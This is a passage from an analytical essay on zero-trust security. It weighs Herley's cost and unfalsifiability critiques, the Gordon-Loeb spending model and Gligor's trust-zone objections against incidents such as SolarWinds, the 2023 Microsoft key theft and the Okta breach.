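Herley's arithmetic applies most strongly to the parts of zero trust that staff notice: repeated logins, second proofs of identity, and refusals when the engine makes a mistake. Everybody faces these for as long as the system runs. At Espresso Translations, training staff took 22% longer because of the new system, according to a manager quoted by Communications of the ACM. The same manager reported eight possible threats in the first month, including an attempt to log in from São Paulo, but that count doesn't show how many would have done any harm.

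However, many of the checks take no human time. When a laptop presents its certificate, two programs exchange messages and the officer notices nothing. A company can also replace separate passwords for each application with single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once to use everything she is allowed to open. Herley cited an estimate that a typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords to cover them. If single sign-on saves staff more time than the new checks take, ∆Cost is negative. The system then passes Herley's test however rare attacks are, as long as it does not make them more likely or more harmful and the company counts its own costs separately.

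This answers the objection for a well-built system, although the firm could have bought single sign-on just for convenience, without assuming anything about intruders. Single sign-on also makes the login service a more valuable target. The remaining objection is that designers should count staff time as a cost, including the time an employee spends asking for access she turns out to need. "Never trust, always verify", taken literally, sets no limit on that time.

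### Critics who name zero trust

Spencer and Pizio (2024) attack the doctrine directly in *De-perimeterising Zero Trust*. Drawing on interviews and archives about the Jericho Forum and its successors, the two University of Warwick researchers argue that early members of the forum began by asking what an organisation values, and that this question faded once zero trust took over. Members liked the example of cash machines that stain their banknotes during a robbery. The bank destroys the notes to stop the thief from profiting, which makes sense only to someone who has noticed that the bank and the thief want different things. Spencer and Pizio also tell vendors to stop presenting zero trust as a generic destination for best practice.

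Supporters of zero trust accept some of this. *4 Mindset Shifts for Making Zero Trust Work in the Real World* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells organisations to begin by asking "what exactly are we protecting?" and admits that they often overlook the question. Neglect of value therefore seems to be common in practice, though it isn't part of the doctrine.

In the Warwick briefing, Spencer and Pizio also argue that "zero trust" presents employees as suspects, and that staff who expect blame will stop admitting when they couldn't follow a procedure. Security teams need those admissions to find out where the procedures fail. Zero trust does involve some suspicion of staff. Kindervag's main example was a dishonest help-desk worker, and a contextual algorithm watches how many records the personnel officer opens. Defenders of zero trust can answer that Kindervag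 withdrew trust from packets of data, not from colleagues, but they are only partly right. The worry about reporting is plausible but untested, since the briefing calls itself an opinion piece and doesn't measure whether staff report fewer problems under zero trust. As an alternative, Spencer and Pizio suggest decoys, such as fake files and accounts, which honest staff have little reason to touch.

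Lim (2026), in *Zero Trust*, also criticises the field by name, complaining that vendors promise too much and deliver too little, and that no organisation operates with absolute zero trust. Lim is criticising how zero trust is marketed more than the assume-breach premise.

### A claim that no observation could refute

Dmitri Alperovitch, then head threat researcher at the antivirus company McAfee, gave the doctrine its best-known slogan in 2011. He had been investigating intrusions at more than 70 organisations, and in *Operation Shady RAT* he divided about 2,000 of the world's largest firms into "those that know they've been compromised and those that don't yet know". People soon repeated it about companies of every size. As director of the FBI, Robert Mueller used a variant, that there are only companies "that have been hacked and those that will be" (quoted in Alder 2016, *Data Breach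 Claims*).

No search result could count against Alperovitch's rule or Mueller's. Suppose the accountancy firm hires investigators, who search every machine and find nothing. By Alperovitch's rule, the firm has been breached and doesn't yet know it. By Mueller's, it will be hacked later.

Herley (2016) showed in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that the problem is general. One successful attack proves a system insecure, but no period without an attack proves it secure, because one may still come. A prediction that something bad will happen therefore can't be proven false unless it includes a date.

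From this Herley derived that a claim that a defensive measure is necessary to avoid harm can't be refuted. Refuting it would take a system that lacks the measure and will never come to harm, and nobody can observe that a system will never come to harm. A claim that a measure is sufficient is easy to refute, because one successful attack on a system that has the measure is enough. He warned that people go from saying a measure is enough to saying it is required, and that no evidence can show the second claim to be wrong.

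He considered several ways out:

- Experts could define security as meeting a list of goals. An attack can show that the list is too short, but nothing can show that it is too long.
- They could prove their claims mathematically. A proof that a measure is necessary must start from an assumption about what attackers can do, and no observation exposes that assumption if it is wrong. (A broken cipher would refute Dolev and Yao's assumption about encryption, but no number of quiet networks could refute their assumption about the saboteur.)
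- They could claim only that a measure improves security. But if users with and without it fare equally well, its supporters can say that the main defence hasn't failed yet, that attackers found an easier route, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the figures.

As a result, experts have reasons to add measures and none to remove them. Herley gave the example of the rule that each account needs its own password. A user with strong random passwords for 100 accounts would have to remember the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. No one can rank the measures either, and a survey he cited found that 231 security experts disagreed widely about which ones matter. He thought the waste was most serious where costs recur, as with a daily check, rather than where a company pays once, as with the analysis of an encryption method.

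Mueller's saying falls under the first step of the argument, because it gives no date. Alperovitch's is about the past and the present, so it also needs the premise that no search can show a network to be clean. That premise is right in practice, because a skilled intruder may leave no trace, but a search can still change the odds. Suppose that a firm starts with a 20% chance of harbouring an intruder, and that investigators find four out of five intruders and raise no false alarms. If they find nothing, the firm's chance falls to about 5%, yet under the slogan it is still treated like a firm that has never searched.

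Alperovitch has since revised the slogan. He told Hackett (2019), in *What Separates the Hacks and the Hack-Nots*, that there is now a third type of company, one that can defend itself. By then he was a founder of CrowdStrike, which sells such defences, so he had a commercial reason for optimism. The article supports his claim with the example of NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack that wiped computers around the world. Boeing and Johnson & Johnson did business in Ukraine, where the attack began, but escaped damage because they had already patched the flaw it used. They may still have had other intruders, but the example gives them credit for ordinary prevention, which the original slogan could not do.

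The usual reply is that the premise "an attacker is present" is an instruction to designers, not a factual claim, so asking whether it is true is a mistake. Likewise, a shipbuilder who fits lifeboats is not predicting that the ship will sink. In a discussion published by Communications of the ACM, Michael Loftus describes zero trust as an approach to authentication and managing risk, in which engineers stop granting any part of the environment implicit trust.

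That answers Herley's objection to the premise, which his argument may even support. His remedy for an unfalsifiable claim is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. "If an attacker has the bookkeeper's password and laptop, this design will keep the client database out of reach" is such a claim, and a red team can refute it in an afternoon. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends the same general method of using counterexamples to improve security claims. If a perimeter defender promises only to keep intruders out, there is less left to test once an intruder gets in.

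But the test supplies the intruder, so it can show whether the defences work once someone is inside. It doesn't measure how often breaches happen, so it can't justify the price. Anyone who recommends zero trust to a firm because "you have already been breached" is making the factual claim again, and Herley's objection applies in full. To make that claim testable, they would have to name a kind of firm, a period and a method of search, and say what proportion of firms they expect to find compromised. The accountancy firm can't settle the matter from its own experience, because with a 3% chance of a breach each year, it would wait about 33 years on average for one.

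## The case that assume-breach is proportionate defence

The accountancy firm can't learn from its own history how likely a breach is, but it still has to decide what kind of attacker to design against. Supporters of assume-breach can reply to critics that the doctrine makes only one worst-case assumption, about where the attacker is. Defenders still judge everything else about the attacker, and every spending decision, by likelihood and cost. On this view, assume-breach is proportionate defence based on a better estimate of the attacker.

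### Position, capability, knowledge and aim

A threat model has to specify at least four properties of the attacker. Position is what the attacker already controls, such as a laptop, an account or a network connection. Capability is what the attacker can do from there. Knowledge is what the attacker has found out about the organisation's systems and rules, and aim is what the attacker wants. Rose and colleagues don't divide the problem this way; the division is an interpretation of their text, meant to show how much of the worst case they adopt.

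A designer could assume the worst on all four counts, with an attacker who controls the policy engine, can break any encryption, knows every rule and wants to destroy the company. No design would stop such an attacker, and Mickens was mocking researchers who imagine one close to this.

Rose and colleagues assume that the attacker is already on the organisation's own network, which is close to the worst-case position. But they don't ask designers to assume that the attacker has also taken over the policy engine.

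They assume the worst about who can read and alter traffic, but their remedy is encryption, which would be useless against an attacker who could break it. They base their assumptions about attackers' other abilities on reports of recent flaws and attacks.

Zero-trust guidance treats the attacker's knowledge as limited, since organisations would have little reason to hide anything from an attacker who knew everything. It recommends that users see only the resources they need, and it warns that stored traffic records and network diagrams could help an intruder plan an attack. The tool that holds the access rules is a particular worry because it could show which accounts are worth stealing. The guidance recommends the strictest access rules for all of this material. According to the guidance, different attackers are also likely to value different accounts, so an organisation has to consider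 who would want what it has.

So the return to worst-case thinking is only partial. Schneier's complaint about acting as if the worst were certain applies to the attacker's position, but much less to the other three properties.

Defenders have good reason to assume that an attacker is inside the network without also assuming that the attacker can break modern encryption. An ordinary criminal can get inside with a stolen password, but almost no one can break the encryption. This reason would be much weaker if attackers hardly ever got inside, so the argument still depends on actual intrusion rates.

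### Acceptable risk in the NIST text

Rose and colleagues consider cutting off all network access to a resource and letting staff use it only from a terminal connected to it. A designer who was certain an intruder was present and ignored the effect on people's work would choose this very safe option. Rose and colleagues reject it as "disproportionately restrictive in the majority of cases", because it could stop people from doing their work. A federal agency can't perform its mission without accepting some risk, they write, so it should identify and evaluate each risk and then either accept or reduce it.

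The same reasoning applies to the access rules. An organisation bases them on business needs and acceptable risk, and it can set different rules for more sensitive data. The sixth tenet itself includes balancing repeated checks against their expense and inconvenience.

Rose and colleagues also want organisations to introduce zero trust gradually to protect their most valuable data, but they suggest starting with a low-risk process, where a mistake won't disrupt the whole organisation. A purchasing system with few users may be a better place to start than email. Before moving any process, planners should consider whether doing so will slow the work down, annoy users or make the process more fragile. They expect most organisations to run zero trust alongside perimeter defence for "an indefinite period". This gradual approach would be reckless if every part of the network needed protection from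 an intruder who was certainly inside.

However, Rose and colleagues want all communication to take place "in the most secure manner available", with no exception for unimportant data. Taken literally, this means the canteen menu needs the same protection in transit as the payroll. The rule may still be economical, because encrypting everything can cost less than sorting traffic by value. But its wording requires maximum security without any estimate of the likelihood of attack, which counts against the claim that every protection in the document is proportionate.

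NIST's later guide, which includes 19 example builds, has no statutory authority. Co-author Alper Kerman said every organisation's network is unique, "making [zero-trust architecture] a custom build", Cyber Security News reported.

### The British guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, also combines a fixed assumption with a response that varies with risk. Its *Zero trust architecture design principles* (2021) are for organisations that have chosen to build a zero trust system. Designers should assume the network is hostile, as in the NIST text, but they should also identify their key resources and main risks, and judge each request by its risk. The NCSC wrote the principles for large organisations, the public sector and security professionals.

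NCSC's *Network security fundamentals* combines the two ideas when it advises securing certain accounts "proportionately to the risk they pose" if an attacker compromises one. A manager who follows this first imagines the compromise, then uses the likely damage to decide how much protection to buy. But the advice doesn't account for how likely the compromise is, so a manager who relied on it alone could overspend on an account that nobody is likely to steal.

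*Zero trust: is it right for me?*, a post the NCSC published in September 2021, said that not every organisation would be ready, The Cyber Post reported. A full migration can take several years and be very disruptive, and the target design may change before the migration is finished. The organisation has to pay for new products, licences and training. An old payroll system may not support modern logins, and checking the health of employees' own phones may intrude on their privacy. An organisation may also find it hard to leave its supplier later.

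The NCSC also gave reasons to adopt zero trust. Checking every action makes life "very difficult for an attacker", and better logs make a compromise easier to detect. Running costs could also be lower than those of the old network. Ge and Zhu, however, rate implementation costs as high for zero trust and low for perimeter defence.

In slides from August 2023, NCSC staff asked, "Does zero trust address all of your threats?" They recommended threat modelling throughout design and migration, and told organisations to test the new system against their existing one. They had often seen organisations remove a VPN before suitable replacements were in place, which increased the risk. An NCSC architect had already advised keeping traditional controls during the transition, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes zero trust principles*.

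Organisations can also pay for zero trust without getting much of it. In 2026 the NCSC issued guidance on products that control remote access to individual applications. The NCSC warned that many installations still treat network location as a main sign of trust, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber guidance targets legacy trust in network access*. An intruder in such an organisation may be able to reach almost as much as before the purchase.

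### How much security is worth buying

The best-known attempt to calculate a security budget comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list, and describe its risk with three numbers:

- t is the probability that somebody attacks.
- v is the vulnerability, meaning the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm buys no more security.
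- λ is the money the firm loses if the attack succeeds.

They write L for t × λ, so the expected loss is v × L. If the firm spends z on security, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v). The net benefit of the spending is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. In one example, a firm that spends nothing has an expected loss of $400,000, which could represent a 10% chance of an attack that would cost $4 million. The example assumes that every attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing. The first $100,000 halves the chance of success, while the next $100,000 only reduces it from a half to a third.

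| Spending on security | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $100,000 | 50% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | 33% | $133,000 | $333,000 |
| $300,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The best choice is $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss. Spending $300,000 would leave the firm no better off than spending nothing.

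Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad families of formula, the best spending is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In many cases it is much less. The families are

S = v / (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1)

where α and β measure how productive the spending is. The table uses the formula on the left, with α at 0.00001 and β at 1.

The ceiling for the formula on the right can be derived from x, the reduction in expected loss from the first dollar of spending. If x is $1 or less, the firm should spend nothing. If x is more than $1, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is (ln x) / x, which reaches its maximum of 1/e when x is e, or about $2.72. If x is higher still, protection is so effective that a smaller share is enough.

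The ceiling has become a popular rule of thumb, and Active Cyber (2026) called the model a widely applied benchmark. But the ceiling depends on assuming that the firm makes one decision at one moment, about one threat, and cares only about its average loss. Another assumption is that the firm can buy security in small amounts, each less useful than the last. The firm is also assumed to have some security staff and equipment already, so the extra spending involves no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, and they admit there is no simple way to work out the probabilities.

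Other formulas give different results. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) cited a challenge by Jan Willemson, who showed that relaxing a condition he considered unnecessary could raise the best spending to as much as 100% of the expected loss. That could happen if security can only be bought in one large piece. For example, a firm with an expected loss of $100,000 should pay $99,000 for a measure that removes all of it, if nothing cheaper would help.

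Zero trust is closer to that case than to the smooth curve. An organisation has to inventory its devices, put its user directory in order and buy a policy engine before it gets much protection. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost raises the best total spending as a share of the expected loss, and that a large enough one makes the investment uneconomic. So 37% is a poor test of a zero-trust budget. The more useful lesson is that a firm should judge protection by how much it reduces the expected loss, not by how vulnerable the firm feels.

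The other difficulty is that Gordon and Loeb treat the loss, λ, as fixed, so the firm can spend money only on making a successful attack less likely. Assume breach amounts to treating v as close to 1, where their two formulas disagree. The best spending keeps rising as v approaches 1 in the formula on the left, but in the one on the right prevention becomes hopeless, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. In their example with the same L and α, the best spending falls to zero once v passes about 0.7. They compare this to a company's plan to sell a division, when so many people know about the plan that keeping it secret would cost too much. A company in that position needs a way to lose less after the attacker succeeds.

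### Prevention and containment

Containment is spending that reduces the loss after an attacker gets in, for example by dividing up the network or detecting intruders sooner. Adding it to Gordon and Loeb's approach gives a slightly different problem, which they did not study. The company should make this total as small as possible:

prevention cost + containment cost + (probability of entry × loss after entry)

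In this invented example, a company has a 10% chance of an intrusion each year, and an intrusion would cost it $10 million. The company has $300,000 a year to spend on one new programme. Spending it on prevention would reduce the chance of an intrusion to 8%, and spending it on containment would reduce the loss from an intrusion to $4 million.

| Choice | Spending | Chance of entry | Loss after entry | Yearly total |
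|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $0 | 10% | $10m | $1.0m |
| Prevention | $300,000 | 8% | $10m | $1.1m |
| Containment | $300,000 | 10% | $4m | $0.7m |
| Both | $600,000 | 8% | $4m | $0.92m |

Prevention alone makes the company $100,000 a year worse off, while containment alone makes it $300,000 better off. Buying both is better than doing nothing but worse than buying only containment. With containment in place, an intrusion costs only $4 million, so using prevention to cut its likelihood by two percentage points saves $80,000 a year instead of $200,000.

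Containment saves $6 million per intrusion, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance of entry is above 5%; the calculation doesn't assume that a breach is certain. At 3%, the company would lose an average of $120,000 a year by buying containment. It therefore needs to estimate the chance of entry, but only roughly. If its security staff think the chance is somewhere between 7% and 20%, they can recommend containment without agreeing on an exact figure.

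Containment comes out ahead in these figures because the company is assumed to have already bought the cheap, effective kinds of prevention. A company that still lets people log in with only a password might get far more for its money from prevention. If $300,000 cut the chance of entry from 10% to 4%, prevention would also bring the total down to $0.7 million. Containment also becomes less useful as a company buys more of it. If a second $300,000 reduced the loss from $4 million to $3 million, it would save only $100,000 a year, so the company should not spend it. This answers the objection that a firm assuming breach could go on dividing its network for ever.

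Averages may understate the value of containment to a company that could survive a $4 million loss but not a $10 million one. Prevention makes bankruptcy less likely, but containment rules it out if the barriers work as planned. Gordon and Loeb point out that a risk-averse firm should spend more than their model recommends. However, the $300,000 has to include the staff time that Herley complained about.

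### When the programme costs too much

Suppose a shop with six employees has the same 10% chance of an intrusion, but an intrusion would cost it $40,000. Its expected loss is $4,000 a year. A zero-trust programme would cost $15,000 a year, so even if it prevented all the damage, the shop would be $11,000 a year worse off.

The owner can still benefit from assuming a breach without adopting the zero-trust programme. An intruder already on the shop's computer could destroy the accounts and any backup connected to it. A separate backup that costs $500 a year and reduces the loss to $25,000 would save $1,500 a year on average.

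Engineers at Britain's Home Office justify zero trust partly by the size and complexity of large computer estates, which have many boundaries and give an intruder more room to move laterally. A shop with a few computers has much less of that problem. In ITPro's *Is your zero trust model prepared for modern threats?*, the security professor Tom Vazdar says that a multinational bank and a 200-person manufacturer should implement zero trust very differently. In the same article, Paulo Cardoso do Amaral suggests that smaller organisations rely on cloud providers that build the principles into their services. These providers can spread the fixed costs over thousands of customers, which may lower the price enough for the shop to justify it.

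### What would refute this view

Assume-breach would not be proportionate if it required the same costly controls for every asset, whatever the asset was worth. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the best level of spending rises with the loss at stake, and is zero when that loss is small enough. An expensive control that suits the payroll is therefore disproportionate for the canteen menu. A cheap rule can be proportionate even when it applies to everything, because working out the exceptions may cost more than following it.

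By this test, most of what Rose and colleagues recommend is proportionate, and the rule about secure communication is a problem only where compliance is expensive. Detailed government programmes are a harder case. The guidelines introduced in NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) cover 152 activities, by ITPro's count. Vazdar says these are for defence and critical infrastructure, and not every organisation needs so much detail. But defence departments also hold low-risk information, such as canteen menus. If uniform federal requirements demand the same expensive work to protect that information as to protect weapons data, the critics are right about that programme.

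Supporters could always dismiss such a rule as a misreading of the doctrine. But if they did so every time, they would be making the kind of claim Herley objected to, one that no evidence can refute. To avoid this, they would need to say in advance which documents and programmes count as the doctrine, and then accept the verdict on each.

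## The case that zero trust only moves trust to other components

Rose and colleagues exempt the policy engine from the assumption of breach, and technical sceptics focus on that exception. They argue that an organisation that stops trusting its network must instead trust its login service, software suppliers and monitoring tools. An intruder who takes over one of these may do more harm than one who got past the old firewall.

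### Why zero is out of reach

The fullest version of this case is *Zero Trust in Zero Trust?* (Gligor, 2022), a lecture by a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Gligor defines trust as belief in a security property without evidence such as a test or monitoring. Zero trust would then mean having full evidence for every belief about every component. He considers this impractical in general, because it would take every known safeguard plus the strongest available proof that the hardware and software are correct, and he considers it impossible in access control.

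His example is a laptop that requests access. The system tries to determine whether malware has infected the firmware, the built-in program that runs a device such as the disk controller. It can't open the device, so it sends a challenge that clean firmware would answer correctly within a known time. Infected firmware will probably answer wrongly or late, but it could still pass, and more challenges reduce that chance but never to zero. Monitoring the laptop's traffic afterwards can't rule out infection either, because the malware may hide its messages inside legitimate ones, send them very rarely or send none at all.

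Gligor's argument is sound, but it refutes the name "zero trust" more than the design in the NIST document, which is meant only to reduce uncertainty. If the chance of missing infected firmware is one in a million, a company can reasonably admit the laptop.

His objection to trust zones is harder to answer. Zero-trust designs shrink the area behind each checkpoint, but Gligor points out that smaller zones don't necessarily mean less trust, because zones depend on one another. Suppose a company's login service gets its software patches from an update server, which relies on the login service to decide who may publish a patch. Each has its own gateway, yet an intruder who controls either system can take over the other through permitted traffic.

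Dividing the network further can multiply these routes. If every zone depends on every other, there are 20 ways to attack one zone from another with five zones, and 2,450 with 50. These are upper limits, because most zones in a real company depend on only a few others. Gligor proposes splitting one of the zones so that dependence runs in only one direction. For example, the company could set up a small server, with its own credentials, only to patch the login service. The main update server would still depend on the login service, but the login service would no longer depend on the main update server.

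Gligor complains that the NIST design doesn't define these dependencies, which is a little unfair because Rose and colleagues tell organisations to catalogue them before they begin. But cataloguing circular dependencies doesn't remove them, and some dependencies lie outside the organisation. Laptops receive firmware and operating-system updates from their manufacturers, and company networks connect to cloud providers. Gligor argues that trust zones expand in this way "without recourse". Singer and Bishop (2020) observe that choices as ordinary as a software setting or a new supplier create trust relationships, which designers seldom consider.

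Gligor recommends "trust establishment" in place of zero trust. Organisations would gather evidence where they can, deter attackers with audits and punishment, and use recovery plans and insurance to limit the remaining losses. In practice this is close to the managed risk approach in the NIST document. *Beyond "Zero Trust"* (2023), the abstract of a conference talk, makes the stronger claim that zero-trust architectures often fail to limit lateral movement, but it gives no figures.

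### What NIST admits about the control plane

Rose and colleagues concede much of the sceptics' point. They warn that an intruder who takes over the control plane controls access, and that any administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules can make an unapproved change, or a mistake that disrupts the organisation's work. They recommend careful configuration, monitoring and an audited log of every change. But an audit may find a bad change only after an intruder has used it, and it won't help if the intruder can also edit the log.

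The control plane can also stop working. Resources can't connect to each other without the policy administrator's permission, so an attacker who floods it with traffic can halt the business. A cloud provider could do the same by accident, and Rose and colleagues write that an operational error "could prevent an entire enterprise from functioning". They suggest running copies in several places, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Each copy also gives an intruder another place to look for the rules and keys. If the supplier is the problem, proprietary data formats may make it extremely expensive to leave.

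### Every monitor is another way in

Zero trust calls for an organisation to inspect and log as much as it can. In *Cybersecurity Challenges and Opportunities*, Talbot (2011), who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons research centre, questioned whether that makes anyone safer. He argued that an analyst, an administrator and an adversary all need the same things: every packet that enters or leaves a site, a history of the traffic and the tools to analyse it. He concluded that each program or person added to monitor a communication makes a compromise more likely.

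The arithmetic is simple if each monitor has the same independent chance, q, of falling to an attacker in a year. With n monitors, the chance that at least one falls is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, the chance is about 10% with ten monitors and about 45% with 60. Sixty is realistic, since Gligor, Perrig and Basin (2023), in *Determining an Economic Value of High Assurance for Commodity Software Security*, cite averages of 60 to more than 75 security tools per company. The 1% is invented, and the formula treats every tool as equally dangerous, although one that can read all email matters far more than one that counts failed logins.

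It also leaves out the intrusions that the monitors catch. Talbot overstated the conflict when he called detection and protection "mutually exclusive". A company can limit what a monitoring tool can access and delete its records quickly, and Talbot's own remedies include leaving no trace of transferred data. But his warning fits the best-known supply-chain attack of the following decade fairly well, because the compromised product was a monitoring tool.

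### SolarWinds: a genuine signature on a bad update

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for monitoring large networks, and customers gave it wide access to do this. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion. They added their own code before the company signed the update. In 2020, customers' computers verified the signature and installed the update.

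SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the compromised update. According to the White House, the intruders went further into the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In some of those networks, they moved on to the login system. When an employee uses single sign-on, the login service gives her browser a token, a digital statement of who she is, signed with a secret key. Applications accept the token because the signature is valid. The intruders obtained signing keys and used them to create their own tokens, which let them impersonate employees without a password or a second proof of identity.

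Zero trust would have helped early in this attack. The planted code needed instructions from a server on the internet, and a network-monitoring program has little reason to contact unfamiliar addresses, so a strict least-privilege rule could have cut it off. Zero trust would have helped much less after the attackers stole a signing key, because a token forged with that key misleads the policy engine about who is making a request. The engine might still detect an unfamiliar device or activity at odd hours, but an intruder who has studied the network can try to avoid both.

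### Microsoft: one key for everyone's email

The 2023 intrusion at Microsoft began with a cloud provider's signing key. The SolarWinds intruders had also used a signing key, but only in the last stage of their attack. The fullest account of the Microsoft intrusion is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body. The board's deputy chair was Dmitri Alperovitch, the source of the slogan about companies that don't yet know they have been compromised.

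Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer email accounts, and intended to retire it in March 2021. Its staff replaced such keys by hand, but stopped doing so in 2021 after the process was linked to a major cloud outage. Nothing alerted them to the age of the keys still in use. Microsoft had also published a common list of the keys for consumer and business accounts, without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart. Its business email service therefore accepted tokens signed with the old consumer key.

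A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the inquiry links to the Chinese government, used the key to enter mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key and the software fault together could open almost any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. No barrier in the system limited the number of victims, which was small because the spies wanted particular people's email.

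Customers could do little to prevent this, however well they had arranged their own networks, because Microsoft's service was accepting the forged tokens. But one customer, the State Department, detected it with an alert it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which examined a log of mailbox access available only with a premium licence. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity in June 2023 could have passed for normal, but staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft. So an extra monitor exposed the theft, which is evidence against Talbot's claim that detection and protection exclude each other.

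Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, including that it had a quantum computer that could break encryption. By March 2024 Microsoft still didn't know. It suspected a connection with a 2021 intrusion, when the same group entered Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's device. Microsoft had bought the engineer's company and issued corporate credentials without noticing that the device was already compromised. Checking a device before admitting it is standard zero-trust practice, so the 2021 intrusion is better evidence for zero trust than against it.

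Microsoft had told its staff since 2009 to treat every identity and network as compromised, yet it relied on a seven-year-old key. The Cyber Safety Review Board judged the intrusion preventable and found that other large cloud providers had controls that could have blocked or detected it. A provider can therefore apply assume-breach to its own signing keys by replacing them automatically, limiting what each can open, and looking for tokens its systems didn't issue. Microsoft's reason for stopping the replacements also shows how the two dangers in the NIST document can conflict. Changing a key risks an outage for every customer, while keeping it gives a thief more time to use it.

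### Okta and Cloudflare: a recording sent to the help desk

Okta runs login services for other companies, so it is a large part of its customers' control plane. When a customer reports a fault, Okta's support staff may ask for an HTTP Archive file, which records the traffic between a browser and a website. Some of these files contained live session tokens. TechTarget reported that in autumn 2023 an attacker used stolen credentials to enter the support system, took tokens from the files and impersonated users at several customers, including Cloudflare, BeyondTrust and 1Password. The attacker could do this with files from the help desk, without breaking Okta's login service, which is very close to what Talbot feared.

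Okta's customers noticed the breach before Okta did. 1Password stopped suspicious activity and reported it in late September. BeyondTrust reported the same kind of attack on 2 October and, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, spent the next 17 days pressing Okta to acknowledge it. On 18 October the attacker used a stolen token against Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network and sells zero-trust products.

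Two days later, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) published Cloudflare's account, *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*. They report that the attacker used an open session with administrator privileges and compromised two employees' accounts on Okta's platform. Cloudflare detected this more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach. They credit fast detection and the company's zero-trust architecture, and write that they had verified that the attack affected no customer information or systems.

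That account was premature. Early in 2024 Cloudflare disclosed that an intruder had used material from the Okta breach to get further into its systems. *Cloudflare Hacked Following Okta Compromise* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2024) reports that the intruder reached work tickets, internal wiki pages and source code. Cloudflare admitted that it had not replaced one token and three service-account credentials stolen in October, because it wrongly believed they were not in use. The company had responded to a known breach without assuming that the attacker still held everything stolen in it.

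The claim about customers held up better. In the later disclosure, quoted by TechTarget, Cloudflare's executives wrote that the intruder had made no changes to the company's global network. If so, an attacker with credentials stolen from a trusted supplier got into the office systems but did not get control of the network that customers use, which would be a success for internal barriers. But both accounts come from a company that sells such barriers, and we can't tell from them how far the intruder would have got without the barriers.

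Products that enforce zero trust can have flaws themselves. In 2025, researchers from the security company AmberWolf presented the results of a seven-month study of such products. The talk's title described a way into thousands of cloud-based VPNs "With One Bug". Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled?* accepts that the researchers found significant flaws in several products, but calls the talk's verdict of "total bust" overblown. Forrester published the original zero-trust report, so it has some reason to defend the idea. AmberWolf found the flaws in laboratory research, which doesn't show that criminals used them.

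### A smaller part to guard

Supporters of zero trust can grant nearly all of this and still defend the design. On a flat network of 2,000 machines, any machine may be the weak point. If most of the trust sits in a login service, a policy engine and a few signing keys, a company can keep those components off ordinary laptops, assign its best staff to them and examine every change, which it could never do for 2,000 machines.

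Gligor has helped strengthen this argument. Gligor and colleagues propose isolating small, critical pieces of software and proving mathematically that they have the required security properties. They report that the cost of such proofs has fallen from about $362 per line of code for seL4, an operating-system core verified about a decade earlier, to under $40 for EverCrypt, a cryptographic library. Large programs are still impractical to verify, but Gligor and colleagues consider about 70,000 lines practical.

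Gligor and colleagues test the economics with a typical American company that suffers three breaches a year at $2.9 million each, or $8.7 million. The same amount would pay for proofs of three components of 72,500 lines. If all three attacks were aimed at those components, the proofs would pay for themselves in a year. If the attackers went elsewhere, the software's producer would have to recover the cost by spreading it over many customers. Gligor and colleagues set the probability of a breach at 1, partly because the NSA suggests it, which repeats the mistake of using the assumption of breach to set a budget. They also cite survey figures for the three breaches, so the estimate has some support.

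A proof covers only the property that somebody thought to state. A token checker proved to accept only business keys for business accounts would have kept Storm-0558 out of the State Department's email, but it would still have accepted a forged token signed with a stolen business key. Proving that Orion's source code was correct would not have protected SolarWinds' customers, because the intruders added their code during the software build.

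### One failure, every customer

Organisations are also more likely to share a component that is small and well guarded. Suppose that 1,000 firms each run their own login service, and that each has a 5% chance of losing control of it in a year. On average, 50 firms are compromised each year, but almost certainly never all 1,000 at once. Now suppose they all move to one provider, whose experts reduce the chance to 0.5%. The average falls to five firms a year, but about once in 200 years all 1,000 are compromised together, and in the other years none are.

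Any single firm should take that offer, because its own risk has fallen by nine-tenths. A government responsible for all 1,000 must also consider that the damage may grow faster than the number of victims, because the number of investigators is limited and the firms may depend on each other. After the Microsoft intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board found that only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and that some of them took its warnings for spam. The security company Wiz concluded that the stolen key could sign tokens for many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported, so customers had trouble working out their own blast radius.

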